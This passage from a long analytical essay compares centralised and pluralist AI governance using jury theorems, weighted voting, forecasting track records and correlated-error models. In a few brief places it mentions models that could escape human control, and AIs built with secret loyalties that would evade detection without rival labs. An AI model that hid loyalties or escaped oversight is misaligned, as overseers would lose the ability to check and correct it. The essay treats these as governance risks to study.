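The first step holds for some of these organisations' work. Nobody knows the best way to make a very capable model safe, and it's hard to predict whose approach will succeed. Checking whether a model can carry out a known type of attack is more predictable, and on Landemore's current view experts should do most of it.

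Deliberation is more of a problem, because even organisations that share their unfinished work can improve on one another's safeguards only if they broadly agree on what counts as an improvement. A company worried about revenue and an agency worried about national security may rank the same two safeguards differently. They could then get stuck, like the two solvers who couldn't agree to move from b to c.

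The third step is the weakest here, because a lottery produces a varied group only if it draws from a large and varied population, and the leading AI labs are not one. Investors, governments and the cost of computing power determine which labs exist. A new member can add a lot to a small group, but only if it differs from the others. On the twelve-step ring, a fourth random solver adds about 1.3 new steps on average, while an eleventh adds less than 0.2. An organisation with thousands of staff may already know most of the available methods, so a second one like it would add little. With so few labs, we can infer almost nothing about their diversity from their number, so we have to examine how each one works.

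The diversity prediction theorem still holds, because it applies to any number of guesses. If four agencies estimate the probability that a model will cause serious harm, the squared error of their average estimate can't exceed the average of their individual squared errors. But someone has to collect the estimates and act on the result.

Majority voting is riskier. Suppose three agencies examine a model, one for hacking, one for biological weapons and one for its ability to escape human control. In the example of the three voters, a president needed only two strengths out of three, but a model is unsafe if it fails on any one count. If the model is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon, two agencies will vote to release it and one will vote against. The majority will be wrong even though every agency judged its own question correctly.

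## The cases for one centre and for many in AI

A majority vote gives the best-informed agency the same weight as the worst-informed. If we know which agencies judge better, we can give their votes more weight. The formula for the best weights also provides the strongest formal argument for letting a single centre decide.

### How much an expert's vote should count

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, independently worked out which decision rule is most likely to be right when voters differ in competence. The result is for voters who share an objective and err independently, and for questions whose two possible answers are equally likely at the outset. The best rule gives a voter with competence p the weight

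w = log(p / (1 − p))

and chooses the answer with the greater total weight. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by that voter's own odds of being right, p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so we can add up weights as we would add up votes.

Suppose an expert with a competence of 0.9 thinks an AI model is safe, and five people with a competence of 0.6 think it is dangerous. The expert's odds of being right are 9 to 1. Each opponent's are 1.5 to 1, and multiplying the five together gives 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The expert is still slightly more likely to be right, with a probability of 54%. A sixth opponent raises the combined odds to 11.4 to 1, and the expert's probability falls to 44%. The expert's vote carries about 5.4 times the weight of each opponent's.

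A voter's weight depends only on their own competence, but their influence also depends on who else is in the group. In Shapley and Grofman's example of three people with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone. The group is then right 70% of the time, compared with 67% under majority rule. If the first person improves to 0.65, majority rule becomes the best rule and is right 72% of the time.

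In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan use the same weights to extend Feld and Grofman's rule for adding two members so that it covers groups whose members differ in competence. Adding two members to an odd-numbered group makes its majority more likely to be right whenever the newcomers' combined weight exceeds that of the best existing member.

Sometimes a weighted vote is more accurate than either a single expert or an equal vote. Shapley and Grofman consider two people who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the stronger pair alone. Optimal weighting is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the stronger two when they agree and the majority of the other three when they disagree.

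### The break-even point

Nobody weights the judgments of AI labs in this way, so a more realistic comparison is between a centre that decides alone and a group that decides by simple majority. If seven independent labs each have a competence of 0.6, their majority is right 71.0% of the time, which is less often than a centre with a competence of 0.75. Nine such labs are also less accurate than the centre, at 73.3%, while eleven are slightly more accurate, at 75.3%. The table shows the smallest odd-numbered group that beats a given centre.

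| Centre's competence | Members needed at 0.6 | Members needed at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 17 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 41 | 9 |

The result depends heavily on the members' competence. With fewer than a dozen leading labs, a moderately better centre wins if each lab is right 60% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, three labs are enough to beat the same centre.

But the centre could listen to the labs. The vote of a judge with a competence of 0.75 should count about 2.7 times as much as that of a judge at 0.6, so the centre's view should prevail if the labs oppose it four to three, but not if they oppose it five to two. Together they are right 78.3% of the time, more often than either the centre or the seven labs alone. The formula therefore supports giving a better judge extra weight, but only sometimes supports letting that judge decide alone.

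### What supporters of a centre hope to gain

Many proposals for centralising AI borrow the name of CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together, but they use it loosely. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reports that the Simon Institute found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used the name, ranging from an institute that tests models to a joint project that builds them. Others prefer the Manhattan Project as a model, though Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

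Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, gives one of the fullest arguments for a merged project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he compares AI development to a world in which one person has to put up each building alone, without the time or expertise to do it well. Today the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one project, which may not be the most advanced. New Savanna (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as similarly wanting the world's best minds, including philosophers and economists, to take the final steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) together.

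This is a good epistemic reason for a centre, because people who pool their evidence can do better than people who only pool their votes. Suppose three labs each have strong evidence on half of all questions, answer those correctly 90% of the time, and guess on the rest. Each lab is right 70% of the time overall, and their majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they told each other who had strong evidence, ignored the guesses and settled ties with a coin, they would be right 85.9% of the time.

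Brundage's other practical reason is that a project far ahead of its rivals can take its time over safety, and a small rival that cut corners could not catch up. The first step of the plan is to build chips and data centres secure enough that nobody can steal the resulting models. Both reasons would still apply if the centre judged no better than the labs it replaced.

Security measures can also limit the pooling of knowledge. Brundage suggests trying a system that keeps some of the project's researchers from learning about their colleagues' discoveries, so that a single leak would reveal less. If the restrictions were strict, the best researchers would be in the same organisation but still unable to combine what they know. Brundage recognises that such a system might go too far.

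Other proposals rely even more on pace and security. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, whose members would ban the largest training runs outside the project. The main benefits it lists are less racing, time to slow down at dangerous moments and a lower risk that one country ends up in control. Its main reservations include worse decision-making and bureaucracy, so it hardly claims that the centre would know best. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues on grounds of power, objecting to leaving such a dangerous technology in the hands of oligarchs.

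A central authority could also set limits without building AI itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of AI training and track AI chips to enforce the cap. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, describes a compromise that combines one limit on pace with many developers and many checkers. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, existing companies would keep training models, but only up to a ceiling on capabilities that the American and Chinese governments would raise together. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor what each model did. The plan would also spread power over more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

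Pooling talent doesn't require having fewer developers. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) urges mid-sized economies to combine their computing power and talent to compete with the leaders. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* similarly proposes a joint European effort with a single talent hub. Each project would merge its members' efforts but increase the number of developers worldwide.

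### What supporters of many hope to keep

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control of it. They therefore favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit damage. They want several regulators, ideally competing with one another, instead of one in charge of everything. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because everyone would then depend on the same few models and safeguards. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines similarly depended on Microsoft Windows.

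This argument relies on independence, and it can succeed even if each of the many is worse than the one. Suppose ten banks use one AI model that has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. If they switched to ten different models, each with a 10% chance, we would expect twice as many banks to have a flawed model. But if the flaws were independent, the chance that all ten banks had one would fall from 5% to one in ten billion.

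The trade is worthwhile if each bank's failure harms mainly its own customers, but terrible if a single flawed model could harm everyone, because the chance of at least one flaw would rise from 5% to 65%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge something similar when they write that defence against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would require central control, and that some of their own proposals might make such a system harder to contain. They advise policymakers to pursue those proposals cautiously and be ready to change course. Their case for many regulators thus depends partly on a forecast about AI.

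They also argue, on more directly epistemic grounds, that if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. Fewer people can then find flaws the developers missed. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. They concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because it requires ordinary policymaking to work better than it does now.

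Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, treat disagreement as lasting and reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would converge on one set of values. They compare society to a patchwork quilt held together by courts, customs and negotiation, and propose that users, app developers, platforms and regulators share authority over how AI behaves. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place in technical support, and applying a single standard to both tends to make AI bland. Like Hayek, they stress knowledge of particular circumstances that a central designer lacks.

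Leibo and colleagues' argument does not count as Condorcet-style, because they do not claim that many authorities will find the correct answer. They even doubt that facts and opinions are very different, since standards of evidence also vary between cultures. That doubt seems wrong for the most dangerous questions about AI, such as whether a model's instructions would produce a working pathogen. Their design also keeps a central layer, where the company that supplies the base model maintains fundamental safeguards. Others adapt the rest.

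Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a research note for Forethought, compare a single Western project with several. They find the effects on most risks unclear:

- A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up.
- It would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would also attract more serious attacks.
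- It would concentrate power, since no Western rival could match it and it would work closely with the US government.

Their best guess is that a single project would probably be worse, because of the last of these effects, but they stress that they are very uncertain. They mention reduced innovation only briefly, but part of their worry about power is about knowledge. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to examine each other's systems, so without rivals someone could more easily build an AI with secret loyalties and escape detection. They also think that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

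### Can anyone pick the best judge?

The formal case for a centre depends on knowing who is more competent. Pluralists reply that nobody can know this in advance, as Landemore argued about politics in general. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect the problem to be especially bad for AI. There is no set of similar past events to use in calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A body's record on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to how it would judge an unprecedented one.

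Centralists can answer that rough estimates of competence are often enough. Shapley and Grofman suggest using people's track records where they exist, and otherwise combining experts' ratings of one another. In their example of a group with two stronger and three weaker members, the group would reach the same decisions if each stronger member had anywhere from 26% to 47% of the total weight, with the rest split equally among the others. Peer ratings are less promising for AI labs, though, because the labs compete and may share the same blind spots.

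We can also calculate how good we have to be at choosing a centre. Suppose one body has a competence of 0.9 and six others have 0.6, but we aren't sure which is which. A majority of all seven is right 79.3% of the time. Giving the decision to one body does better only if we have at least a 65% chance of picking the best one. If we narrowed the choice to two bodies, one of them the best, and flipped a coin, we would have only a 50% chance. A government that chose its centre for political reasons might not do much better.

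If the best body were right only 75% of the time, picking it every time would still not beat the majority, which would be right 75.2% of the time. The pluralist reply is therefore strong when the bodies are close in ability, but weak when one is far ahead and we have good evidence that it is.

Brundage's proposal partly avoids the problem, because it merges the experts from existing projects into a new body instead of picking a winner among those projects. But someone still has to choose who runs the new body, and its judgment would be untested.

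### Diverse advice and divided authority

The same mathematics applies to a single decision-maker with many advisers. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* sets out when such a decision-maker should follow a simple majority of the advisers, a weighted majority or the ablest adviser alone. A president who always followed the majority of a hundred independent advisers would get the full benefit of Condorcet's theorem, even though nobody else would have any authority.

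Diverse advice is different from divided authority. A decision-maker gets diverse advice by hearing from people with different evidence or methods, whereas authority is divided when several bodies can each act on their own judgment or can block one another. The jury theorems and the Hong–Page theorem support only diversity among those who contribute to a decision, so a pluralist who wants divided authority needs a further argument for it.

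One good reason to have many centres is that a single centre may not listen. In the earlier example, the centre and the seven labs were right 78.3% of the time when they weighed all their judgments properly. If the centre always follows its own view, it is right 75% of the time. Its accuracy also falls to 75% if the labs depend on it for contracts or licences and learn to tell it what it wants to hear, and their agreement will also make it too confident. Lindblom noticed that subordinates slant the information they pass up. Advisers who can act for themselves have less reason to do this.

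But a centre that never listens to others still does better than the seven labs' 71%. Its failure to listen is therefore a decisive objection only if it isn't much better than the others to begin with, or if its competence would decline once nobody could challenge it. Hadshar and Davidson's point about rivals gives some reason to expect this decline. They also note that a single project's internal checks would be a matter of policy, and so easier to remove than competitive pressure.

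Labs could also share evidence without sharing authority. *Total research transparency would be nice* considers having AI companies publish all their research, which would let outsiders see how the models were trained while the companies remained separate. The essay acknowledges that this would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the United States' lead over China, and predicts a more limited system of outside audits instead.

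The reverse is also possible, with several decision-makers inside one project. In Forethought's proposal for an international project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone by simple majority. Deploying a model or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could therefore block such a decision but could not make it alone.

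### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree about competence, independence and the decision rule.

Centralists expect a merged body to judge better because it would combine talent and evidence that are now scattered. Pluralists expect it to be slower, more bureaucratic and further from local knowledge. The break-even table shows that which side is right depends on both how competent the labs and agencies already are and how competent the centre would be.

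All the figures for groups in this comparison assume that members err independently. When voters' errors are correlated, Shapley and Grofman recommend dividing the voters into blocs and treating each bloc as a single voter. Suppose our seven labs fall into blocs of three, two and two, and the labs in each bloc always agree because they use the same tests. Any two blocs make a majority, so the seven labs are only as reliable as three independent ones, at 64.8% instead of 71.0%. A centre would face the same problem if its advisers all relied on the same tests.

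The decision rule matters because the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* explains that in such cases we should require one side to win by a sufficiently large margin. If releasing a dangerous model is twenty times as bad as holding back a safe one, we should release a model only if the odds that it is safe are better than 20 to 1. When seven independent labs with a competence of 0.6 say that it is safe, the odds are only about 17 to 1, so even unanimous approval is not enough. Simple majority rule would release it on a vote of four to three, when the odds are 1.5 to 1.

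## Whether those who decide about AI are right more often than wrong

We assumed competences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 when comparing one centre with many labs. The real figures for labs, agencies and states are mostly unknown. An organisation's competence also depends on the kind of question. For example, someone who can reliably tell what a model does today may be a poor judge of what next year's models will do.

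In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. According to Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), its technical predictions mostly held up. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, and roughly how much computing the largest training run of 2024 would use. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a huge surge in AI propaganda and an internet split between ideological camps. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, is also roughly on track technically, but it has China merging its AI labs by mid-2026, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

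Decisions about AI depend on judgments about how fast it will advance, whether a particular model is safe to release, and what a policy will do. There is a fair record of scored forecasts about the pace of AI, a very short one about the safety of particular models, and almost none about the effects of AI policies.

### How fast AI will advance

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, answered 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives scores for the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

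| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Most members of each group must have given the Olympiad result less than an even chance, so a majority vote in either group would have been wrong. An unlikely result doesn't by itself show that a forecast was mistaken, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But by the superforecasters' own figures, the chance of all four results was at most 2.3%, however strongly the results were correlated. The experts were less surprised, but they also gave each result less than an even chance.

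These people overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. For example, they expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys forecasters about every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The score is rough because the test had only 15 problems,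 of which GPT-5.2 solved five.

In spring 2026, the panel still underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

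Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews many such forecasts and finds nearly all of them too slow. Todd sat on the panel and was more optimistic than most, but expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading venues. The respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The respondents also thought that solving a long-standing maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away. Todd reports that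 in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median estimate was about 2054. He also reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

We can't yet score the forecasts for 2047, but they depend heavily on the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. Even for tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year. If these researchers voted on whether machines will be able to do all tasks by 2050, the majority could depend on how we phrased the question.

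*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. If they do, a more representative sample might have been even further off, at least on mathematics.

Some forecasts have been more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed predictions that 352 researchers made in 2016 about 32 milestones, and judged them "just right" overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 volunteers, half of whom expected machines to match people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about a software-repair test, predicting 88% when the result was 80.9%, but they expected only about half the revenue that leading AI companies earned.

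A few forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it has. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to 75%. But since 2022 the broad panels, which most resemble the large groups that pluralists recommend, have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

### Why a larger panel can be worse

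Pooling forecasts usually makes them more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, although it didn't beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Averaging can't remove a bias that most forecasters share, and too few of them guessed high on AI.

When forecasters are each more likely to be wrong than right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is less accurate than one forecaster picked at random. If each has a one in five chance of being right about some kind of milestone, a forecaster picked at random is right 20% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 10% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 1%.

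The obvious remedy, which Dietrich suggests, is to notice the lean and correct for it. Panel members have begun to do this. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, expectations of AI's impact by 2040 rose, and the superforecasters' expectations rose about twice as much. Yet *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

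It is hard to know how large the correction should be. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether AI's recent acceleration would last, so a forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends seemed sensible. If many careful people reasoned this way, their forecasts would all have been too slow for the same good reason, and all too fast if the acceleration had stopped.

### Whether a model is safe to release

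Labs answer this question whenever they release a model, but there are very few cases in which anyone has later scored the answer. The closest thing in the forecasting record concerns OpenAI's ratings of its own models' dangers. Epoch AI's 421 volunteers also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings during 2025:

| Danger | Change | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low to medium | 60% | Rose |
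| Acting without human control | Low to medium | 65% | Rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Rose |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The forecasters leaned toward the correct answer on two of the three ratings whose outcome is known, and were wrong on the one about weapons of mass destruction. Epoch AI thinks they got it wrong mainly because they didn't expect models to give much useful help to people with only basic training.

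But this record shows only how well outsiders predicted OpenAI's verdicts. We would need separate evidence to know whether those verdicts were correct. The persuasion question will never have an answer, because the company being judged also controlled the categories.

A record of actual safety judgments would be hard to collect even if everyone cooperated. If a lab holds back a safe model, nothing happens to reveal the mistake. If it releases a model and no disaster follows, the model may have been safe, or nobody capable of misusing it may have tried yet. Test results can also be misleading.

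We also cannot rely on people's record on other questions. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought various catastrophes were. Short-term accuracy is therefore little help in deciding whose view of the long-term dangers to trust.

### When the judge has something to gain

A lab that judges the safety of its own model earns money if it concludes that the model is safe. This incentive can distort its judgment even if its tests are excellent, and the distortion may not show in its overall record.

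Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous, and a lab's tests give the right answer 90% of the time for safe and dangerous models alike. Then suppose the lab finds a reason to dismiss half of its alarming results. The share of dangerous models it catches falls from 90% to 45%, but it also dismisses half of its false alarms, so the share of safe models it correctly passes rises from 90% to 95%. Its overall competence rises from 90% to 92.5% because safe models are much more common.

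Adding more labs with the same incentive won't help. If each lab independently catches 45% of dangerous models, a majority vote among three labs catches 42.5%, and among seven, 39%. Without the bias from that incentive, a majority vote among three would catch 97%.

It is harder to show how strong such biases are in practice. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that some of the grandest claims about AI may come "with at least one eye on marketing". The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled public predictions, including three by company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of the year. The site deliberately selects the loudest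 predictions, so this is not a fair sample.

Todd's review is more favorable to company leaders. Their predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters. The leaders have a motive to exaggerate, but they also see unreleased models. An outsider who knows the direction of their bias can discount their claims and still learn a lot from them.

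However, outsiders can overestimate how much labs' incentives affect what they publish. Many of Epoch AI's volunteers thought labs would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would invite scrutiny. The volunteers forecast a top score of 62%, but the actual top score was 82%. Epoch AI thinks the volunteers overestimated the labs' reluctance.

A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of a rival country's also has a reason to find its own companies' models safe and the rival's dangerous. This bias may harm a group's judgment less than the labs' bias does, because two rival governments would lean in opposite directions on any given model. For this to help, each government would have to examine the other's models, and a third party would have to take both views seriously.

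### Professional forecasters and bots

If people are poor judges, AI might be an alternative. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on questions from May to August 2026 in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question. This is effectively a tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

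Using larger teams of bots didn't help either. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and teams of 30 or more did worse than a team of the best ten. Feld and Grofman's rule predicts this dilution when new members are much weaker than existing ones.

Bots may also do well partly because they can see people's forecasts. Entrants to the ForecastBench benchmark can see the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A lab that has just finished a new model has no such price to consult.

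This dispute also involves a financial interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a rebuttal, *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Good Judgment says that AI has not equalled its forecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites professionals' large leads in contests like the one Wilson describes, but those leads had almost vanished by spring 2026. Good Judgment may still be right about its clients' questions, which could be of a different kind.

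### What a policy will do

Policy questions are conditional. For example, we want to know what would happen if a government licensed AI models, compared with if it didn't. According to Alexander, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they thought AI was still behind the top human forecasters on conditional questions.

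Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell us what the policy causes. For example, governments might require AI licenses mostly after serious accidents. We could then correctly predict more accidents in countries with licensing, even if licensing prevented some accidents.

American export controls show how hard it is to score a policy judgment afterwards. In November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia chips not approved for export to China had turned up in at least two Chinese data centres. A prediction that the controls would keep out every such chip was therefore wrong, but a prediction that they would greatly slow Chinese AI may still be right. To check the second prediction, we would need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

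The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, as often as they like. This could show whether a forecaster understands cause and effect in the game. The skill may not carry over to AI policy, since even good technical forecasters have a worse record on the political side of AI.

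### What record would settle the matter

It takes many scored judgments to show that someone is right more often than wrong. Someone who flips a coin on 100 yes-or-no questions will get 50 right, give or take about five. A judge with a competence of 0.6 should get about 60, which is just enough to distinguish them from the coin flipper. For a competence of 0.7, about 25 questions would do. The questions have to be independent, and the four on AI in the 2022 tournament were not, because the same burst of progress probably lay behind all four results.

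We would have to score safety decisions about dangerous and safe models separately, or a lab that dismissed its alarms could look better than an honest one. If one model in twenty is dangerous, we would need about 500 models to get 25 dangerous ones. We can't wait for that many releases, so the questions have to be narrower. For example, we could ask whether people with basic training who use a given version of a model will complete a harmless stand-in for a step in making a weapon more often than those who don't use it.

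The developer, rival labs, government agencies and outside forecasters could each write down a probability before the trial. A separate group would run the trial and publish everyone's forecasts, including those for models the developer had decided to hold back. The questions would have to stay fixed, so that no company could drop a category halfway through. We could then see who was right more often than not on each kind of danger, and whether any of them was good enough to be the central judge.

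Governments could introduce a rule in some places or for some companies first, ideally chosen at random, and ask forecasters beforehand how those with the rule would differ from those without it. This could work for a reporting requirement or a new kind of inspection, but not for a treaty between the United States and China, because there would be no group without the treaty to compare against.

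## Whether AI labs and their models make independent errors

A record of scored forecasts would show how often each lab is right and whether the labs are wrong about the same models. If they are, their checks on one another add little, because a second lab would tend to repeat the first lab's mistakes.

### Counting effective votes

We can express the damage from shared errors as a loss of voters. Let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two members are always right or wrong together. The effective number of votes in a group of n members is

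n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Seven labs with a correlation of 0.5 count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 votes.

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys. If n independent estimates each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between every pair raises this to (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the same variance as an average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates.

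| Correlation | 3 members | 7 members | 15 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 4.38 | 6.25 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |

However many members join, the effective number stays below 1/ρ.

The formula is only a rough guide to a majority vote because it describes the variance of an average. Suppose seven labs each have a competence of 0.6. On half of all questions they rely on the same outside test, which is right 60% of the time, and on the other half they judge independently. The correlation between any two labs' answers is then 0.5. The majority of the seven is right 65.5% of the time, and the majority of a very large number of such labs would be right 80% of the time.

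Now suppose that the labs share no test, but half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each lab is right 95% of the time on the easy questions and 25% on the hard ones. Their competence is still 0.6 and the correlation still about 0.5, but a majority of seven labs is right only 53.5% of the time, and a majority of a very large group only 50%.

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) prove a limit on how much majority voting can change accuracy. For yes-or-no questions on which all members are equally accurate, the accuracy of a very large majority differs from a single member's accuracy p by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). If p is 0.6 and the correlation ρ is 0.5, the limit is 24 percentage points, so the large group's accuracy must lie between 36% and 84%. That range is too wide to predict a group's reliability from its effective number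 of votes alone.

### Copying an opinion leader

In a different model, the correlation comes from an opinion leader, an outside source that each voter copies with some probability. Otherwise, the voter judges independently. The leader could be a pundit or, for AI labs, a well-known evaluator.

If the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by not copying and then judging correctly. For a voter with a competence of 0.6 who copies with probability one sixth, that chance is 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. If voters copy more often than that, each is more likely to be wrong than right whenever the leader is wrong, and the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong too. The group is then no more reliable than the leader, so Condorcet's guarantee that a large group is almost certain to be right no longer holds.

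More competent voters can copy more often before this happens. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) gives the limit as Δp / (1 + Δp), where Δp is how much more likely voters are to choose the right option than a wrong one. With two options, voters who are right 60% of the time have a Δp of 0.2, so the limit is about 17%. It rises to about 29% for voters who are right 70% of the time and about 44% for those who are right 90% of the time.

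Very little correlation is enough to break the guarantee. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between two voters is the square of the probability of copying. At a limit of one sixth, the correlation is only 1/36, so a very large group would still have 36 effective votes.

But copying can also help. Suppose seven labs are each right 60% of the time when they judge independently, and each copies the same evaluator 30% of the time. If the evaluator is also right 60% of the time, copying lowers the chance that the labs' majority is right from 71.0% to 67.1%. If the evaluator is right 90% of the time, copying raises it to 84.1%. The labs would do better still to defer to such an evaluator completely, which again supports the argument for a good centre.

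Karge also asks whether it is better to make a group more competent or to make its members copy less. Suppose voters copy with probability π. One group raises its margin Δp by an amount λ, and another reduces its copying by ε. According to Karge, the second group has the better guaranteed minimum chance of success when

ε ≥ λ(1 − π) / (1 + Δp).

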